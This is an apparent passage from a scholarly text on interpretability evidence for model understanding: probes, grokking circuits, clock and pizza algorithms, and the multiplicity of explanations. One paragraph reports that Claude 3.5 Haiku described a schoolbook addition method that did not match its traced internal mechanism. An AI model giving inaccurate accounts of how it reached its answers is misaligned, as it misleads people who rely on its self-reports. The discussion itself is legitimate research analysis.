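They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small program trained to work out some fact, here the contents of each square, from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes its input). Linear probes only take weighted sums of the activations, while nonlinear probes can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the best result for each type.

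| Network | Illegal moves | Squares read correctly by a linear probe | Squares read correctly by a nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 73% | 75% |
| Trained on about 112,000 championship games | 5.17% | 76% | 91% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 0.01% | 80% | 98% |

The untrained network shows why finding information in a model does not prove that the model uses it. Its internal settings are random and nearly all its moves are illegal, yet a probe can read about three quarters of the squares correctly from its activations, compared with 53 percent for always guessing "empty". Some information about past moves survives the random processing, but the network does nothing useful with it.

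The 98 percent figure has another weakness, because a nonlinear probe might compute the state of the board rather than read it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done badly because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, while the network records whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on this distinction classified up to 99.6 percent of the squares correctly.

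To find out whether the network used its record of the board, the researchers changed that record. In 1,000 positions, they shifted the activations so that one disc appeared to belong to the other player. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the shift, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones left out). With the shift, they averaged 0.10. The network's predictions therefore depend on its record of the board.

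This record is only part of the explanation, however. From about the middle of a game, the network often settled on the legal moves before the stage of processing at which probes could read the complete board. A simpler rule about each square's neighbours might be enough late in a game, because few squares are empty by then. Changing the record still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use more than one method at a time.

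Shortcuts can distort probe results, just as they can distort benchmark scores. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of a 30-billion-parameter language model. The probes were right 72 to 97 percent of the time. When the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements, and anyone who had tested them only on statements like those would have reported that the model represents truth.

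### How a network learned to add

The best-understood example of a network moving from memory to calculation is one that learned to add the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle, where 0 follows 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the unseen ones rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

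The finished network treats each number as an angle. It first computes the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b, then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, so counting up by 113 always brings the angle back to where it started. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

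cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one reaches 1 only when c is the right answer. For 55 + 71, the right answer is 13, because 126 − 13 is exactly 113. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network widens such small gaps by adding up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 14 would score about −2.

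A pattern inside a network may have no effect on its predictions, so the researchers tested whether these patterns did. The network did worse than uniform guessing when they removed the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines. Its predictions improved when they instead removed nearly everything else from its final scores.

They could also apply these tests to earlier versions of the network, saved during training.

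| Passes through the training sums | Training sums | Unseen sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Score rises to 100% | Low | It memorises individual sums |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | 100% | Low | The sine-and-cosine circuit forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | 100% | Score rises to nearly 100% | The memorised sums fade |

The score on unseen sums can distinguish a network that relies on memory from one that has learned to calculate, whereas the training score is perfect in both cases. But for about 8,000 passes, neither score gave much sign that a circuit was forming. The researchers detected the circuit by removing the five key values of k from the network's output, which did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums as training went on.

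Nanda and colleagues knew which values to remove only because they had already taken the finished network apart. Their method therefore explained the jump after it happened, and they say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. They do have a good explanation of why the network came to use the circuit instead of memorised sums. Training penalised large weights, and the circuit needs smaller weights than memorising sums does. The jump never happened without this penalty or something similar.

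*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in another type of network, an image generator that had learned to do such sums with pictures of numbers.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks learn the same sums in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add the numbers 0 to 58 on a circle, where 0 follows 58. Some networks added angles, much like moving a clock hand forward three hours. Others used a method the researchers called the pizza, because it works inside the circle.

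A pizza network places both numbers on the circle and finds the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 16, which is the same as 4 on a clock. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying which line the point is on.

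The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for scoring a possible answer c make the weakness visible:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a clock face, w is 30 degrees. For 1 and 7, the extra factor is the cosine of 90 degrees, which is 0, so every answer gets the same score. For 1 and 2, the factor is 0.97 and makes little difference.

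Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. One such network got 100 percent of sums right with all its circles, the same as a clock network, but only 32.8 percent when the researchers left it with a single circle. Which method a network learned depended on its design, mainly how much it could use attention, a component that in effect lets it multiply its inputs.

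Neither of these networks clearly counts as understanding addition better than the other. They give the same answer to all 3,481 sums, so a behaviourist has little reason to distinguish them, except perhaps that the pizza network's confidence varies with the gap between the two numbers being added. Someone who makes Block's weak demand can accept both, since neither looks up its answers. The strong demand does not clearly favour either, because each has the kind of compact circuit that Beckmann and Queloz treat as the mark of principled understanding.

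Clocks and pizzas may be two versions of a single algorithm, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. The method they describe resembles identifying a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In the networks, each circle similarly favours a group of possible answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

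If McCracken and colleagues are right, the clock and the pizza differ about as much as two programs that carry out the same procedure but store their data differently. Whether two systems "do it the same way" then depends on how detailed the description is. People who say that the inner process determines whether a system understands need to specify the level of detail.

### Partial rules in large language models

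According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do sums using a "bag of heuristics", a large number of internal rules that each respond to a narrow numerical pattern. For 36 + 59, one rule might favour answers in the nineties and another might favour answers that end in 5. Each rule allows several wrong answers, but only 95 satisfies both.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the size of the answer, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

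Claude's explanation described a correct method, but not the one the model had used internally. This matters for tests because examiners treat a good explanation as a sign of how the pupil reached the answer. Claude's explanation and answer came from different processes, so each needs its own test. People also give mistaken accounts of how they do things, but a child who explains carrying correctly has usually used it.

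A model that uses partial rules may still be able to add. The network that adds on a circle also combines several incomplete clues, since no single value of k clearly separates the right answer from its neighbours. The important difference is that this network's five clues are enough for every sum it can receive, whereas rules for narrow patterns may not cover longer numbers. By Levesque's standard, a method counts as addition if it works for any list of numbers or could easily be made to, and nobody has shown this for the partial rules.

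The same Anthropic study found a more impressive mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku's verse. At the end of a couplet's first line, before the model had written any of the second, components for possible rhyming words were already active. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the second line changed. This is good evidence that the model planned ahead, at least over one line. People who describe language models as merely choosing the next word have to account for it.

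Anthropic had earlier shown that single concepts can have a causal role in a large model. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which a pattern of activity responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Researchers forced this pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of saying that it had none. The pattern clearly affects what the model writes, but such an extreme intervention is weak evidence of how the model uses the pattern in ordinary conversation.

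Studies published in 2026 examine more of what happens inside large models, but they still leave gaps. Sahin and colleagues found that two models pass false-belief tests partly with components that also respond to out-of-date photographs. This is among the most useful results for testers because it bears directly on what a familiar test measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* also lists a study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who switched off a set of internal activity called J-space and argued from the effects that it is involved in higher-order tasks.

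The same book surveys the evidence for five abilities, including linguistic understanding, world models and theory of mind. For language models on their own, it rates the mechanistic evidence as "growing" for world models and "sparse" for the other four. For agents studied as they interact, it lists no mechanistic evidence. Such evidence is scarce partly because this research requires access to a model's weights, which developers of the strongest models usually keep private. Developers can study their own models, but outsiders cannot easily check the results.

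### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A model can also predict almost perfectly and still have a badly distorted picture of what it is predicting. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers forced unusual but legal detours. The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions and found it full of impossible streets and flyovers.

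In 2025, researchers trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the orbits accurately, but the force laws implied by their predictions, unlike Newton's, did not carry over to new problems. A physicist who saw only the predicted orbits could easily have believed that the models had learned the law of gravity.

Tests by Vafa and colleagues suggest that the Othello network did so much better partly because its training data was more varied. An Othello model trained on random games passed their tests of coherence, but one trained on championship games did not. Random play reaches odd positions that experts avoid, much as taxi drivers avoid senseless routes.

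Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their championship network made far more illegal moves than their other network, and the state of the board was harder to read from its activations. But it also trained on less than one percent as many games, so their results cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

The Manhattan map came from the model's outputs, although people often discuss these studies as findings about a model's inner world. The researchers exposed it by choosing routes that would be easy for a traveller with a correct map but not for one who had memorised common routes. A tester could do the same without access to a model's weights.

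### Several explanations of one network

Even complete access to a network may not lead to a single explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. For example, a system could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

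The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole job with the rest removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as simple logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. Both passed the standard causal test perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

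This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say what the network is "really" doing. However, some of the 85 circuits may play no part in how the complete network normally works, even though each can do the job alone. Networks trained on several functions at once also had fewer explanations, which suggests that harder tasks allow fewer. But the number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The final layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 working circuits.

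Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why, though they do not claim that large language models must have it. The analysis of the adding network is more convincing than a single perfect circuit would be, because it rests on several independent kinds of evidence, including the effects of removing the circuit and of removing almost everything else. Even so, McCracken and colleagues later redescribed the same kind of network as working with something like remainders.

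*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, adds that explanations are often incomplete because the mechanism researchers identify may be one of several working together. When they disable one component, others may take over its function, which can make an important component look unimportant. The review also says that current methods work poorly on behaviour that unfolds over many words. This severely limits testers, because a proof or a long software task runs to thousands of words, while a typical mechanistic finding concerns the next word. The review regards these as open problems rather than permanent barriers.

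### Which mechanism counts as understanding?

Even if researchers solved all these problems and agreed on a complete description of how a model answers arithmetic questions, they would still have to decide whether answering that way counts as understanding arithmetic. Suppose the model combines a rough estimate of the answer with a rule for the last digit. One person might call this a trick, while another might point out that people estimate too and know many small sums by heart.

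Evidence from inside a model can therefore show that the model meets a proposed standard for understanding, but researchers must choose the standard on other grounds. Borsboom's causal account of validity has the same limit. Mechanistic research is well suited to finding what causes a test score, but researchers can conclude that reasoning causes it only after they say what would count as reasoning inside a model.

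Standards for understanding are especially suspect when they are chosen after seeing the result. People can then declare that whatever circuit was found is what understanding consists of, or reject it by asking for one more feature that it lacks. It would be better to say in advance which mechanism would support the claim that a model understands and which would count against it. This is fairly easy for addition on a circle, because everyone agrees that a stored list of answers would count against the claim. For a broad ability such as reading with understanding, nobody has proposed a mechanism specific enough to look for.

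### Is inner evidence only a way to predict behaviour?

Someone who holds the behavioural view can accept all these findings and still say they matter only because they help us predict untested behaviour. On this view, a circuit that adds is better than a store of sums because a model with the circuit will get new sums right. A tester who could ask every possible question would not need to know whether the model had the circuit.

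Much of the evidence supports this reply. The adding network has only 12,769 possible sums, so anyone could distinguish the early version from the finished one by testing both on every sum. Vafa and colleagues found the incoherent map from behaviour alone. Many interpretability researchers take a similar attitude to their own work. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that it does not matter if several explanations fit one network, as long as the chosen one helps people predict and control what the network does.

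One answer is that we want to explain behaviour as well as predict it. Yetman borrows an example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and by many routes. If the squirrel has some internal record of where the feeder is, that one fact explains all its successful trips. A list of the trips, however complete, would not explain why they all end in the same place. A behaviourist can agree that the record explains the trips, but she will add that it explains a capacity for behaviour, and that she means this capacity when she says the squirrel knows where the feeder is.

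The complete table of the adding network's answers sharpens the disagreement, because it leaves no untested sum to predict. If evidence from inside a model mattered only for prediction, learning whether a system calculates its answers or looks them up would make no difference here. Most people would think it made some difference to whether the system understands addition.

Without further training, the network could no more add on a circle of 114 numbers than the table could, because its circuit's angles depend on the number 113. A behaviourist therefore can't explain the judgment that only the network understands by appealing to what each system could easily be extended to do, as Levesque did with his pamphlet. Someone who still thinks that only the network understands must believe that how a system gets its answers matters in itself. No further discovery about the two systems could settle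 whether it does, because both sides already agree on how each one works.

Nobody can ask a language model every question, and two models with the same benchmark score may well answer differently on questions the benchmark leaves out. A behaviourist therefore has nearly as much reason as Block to want to know what happens inside the model.
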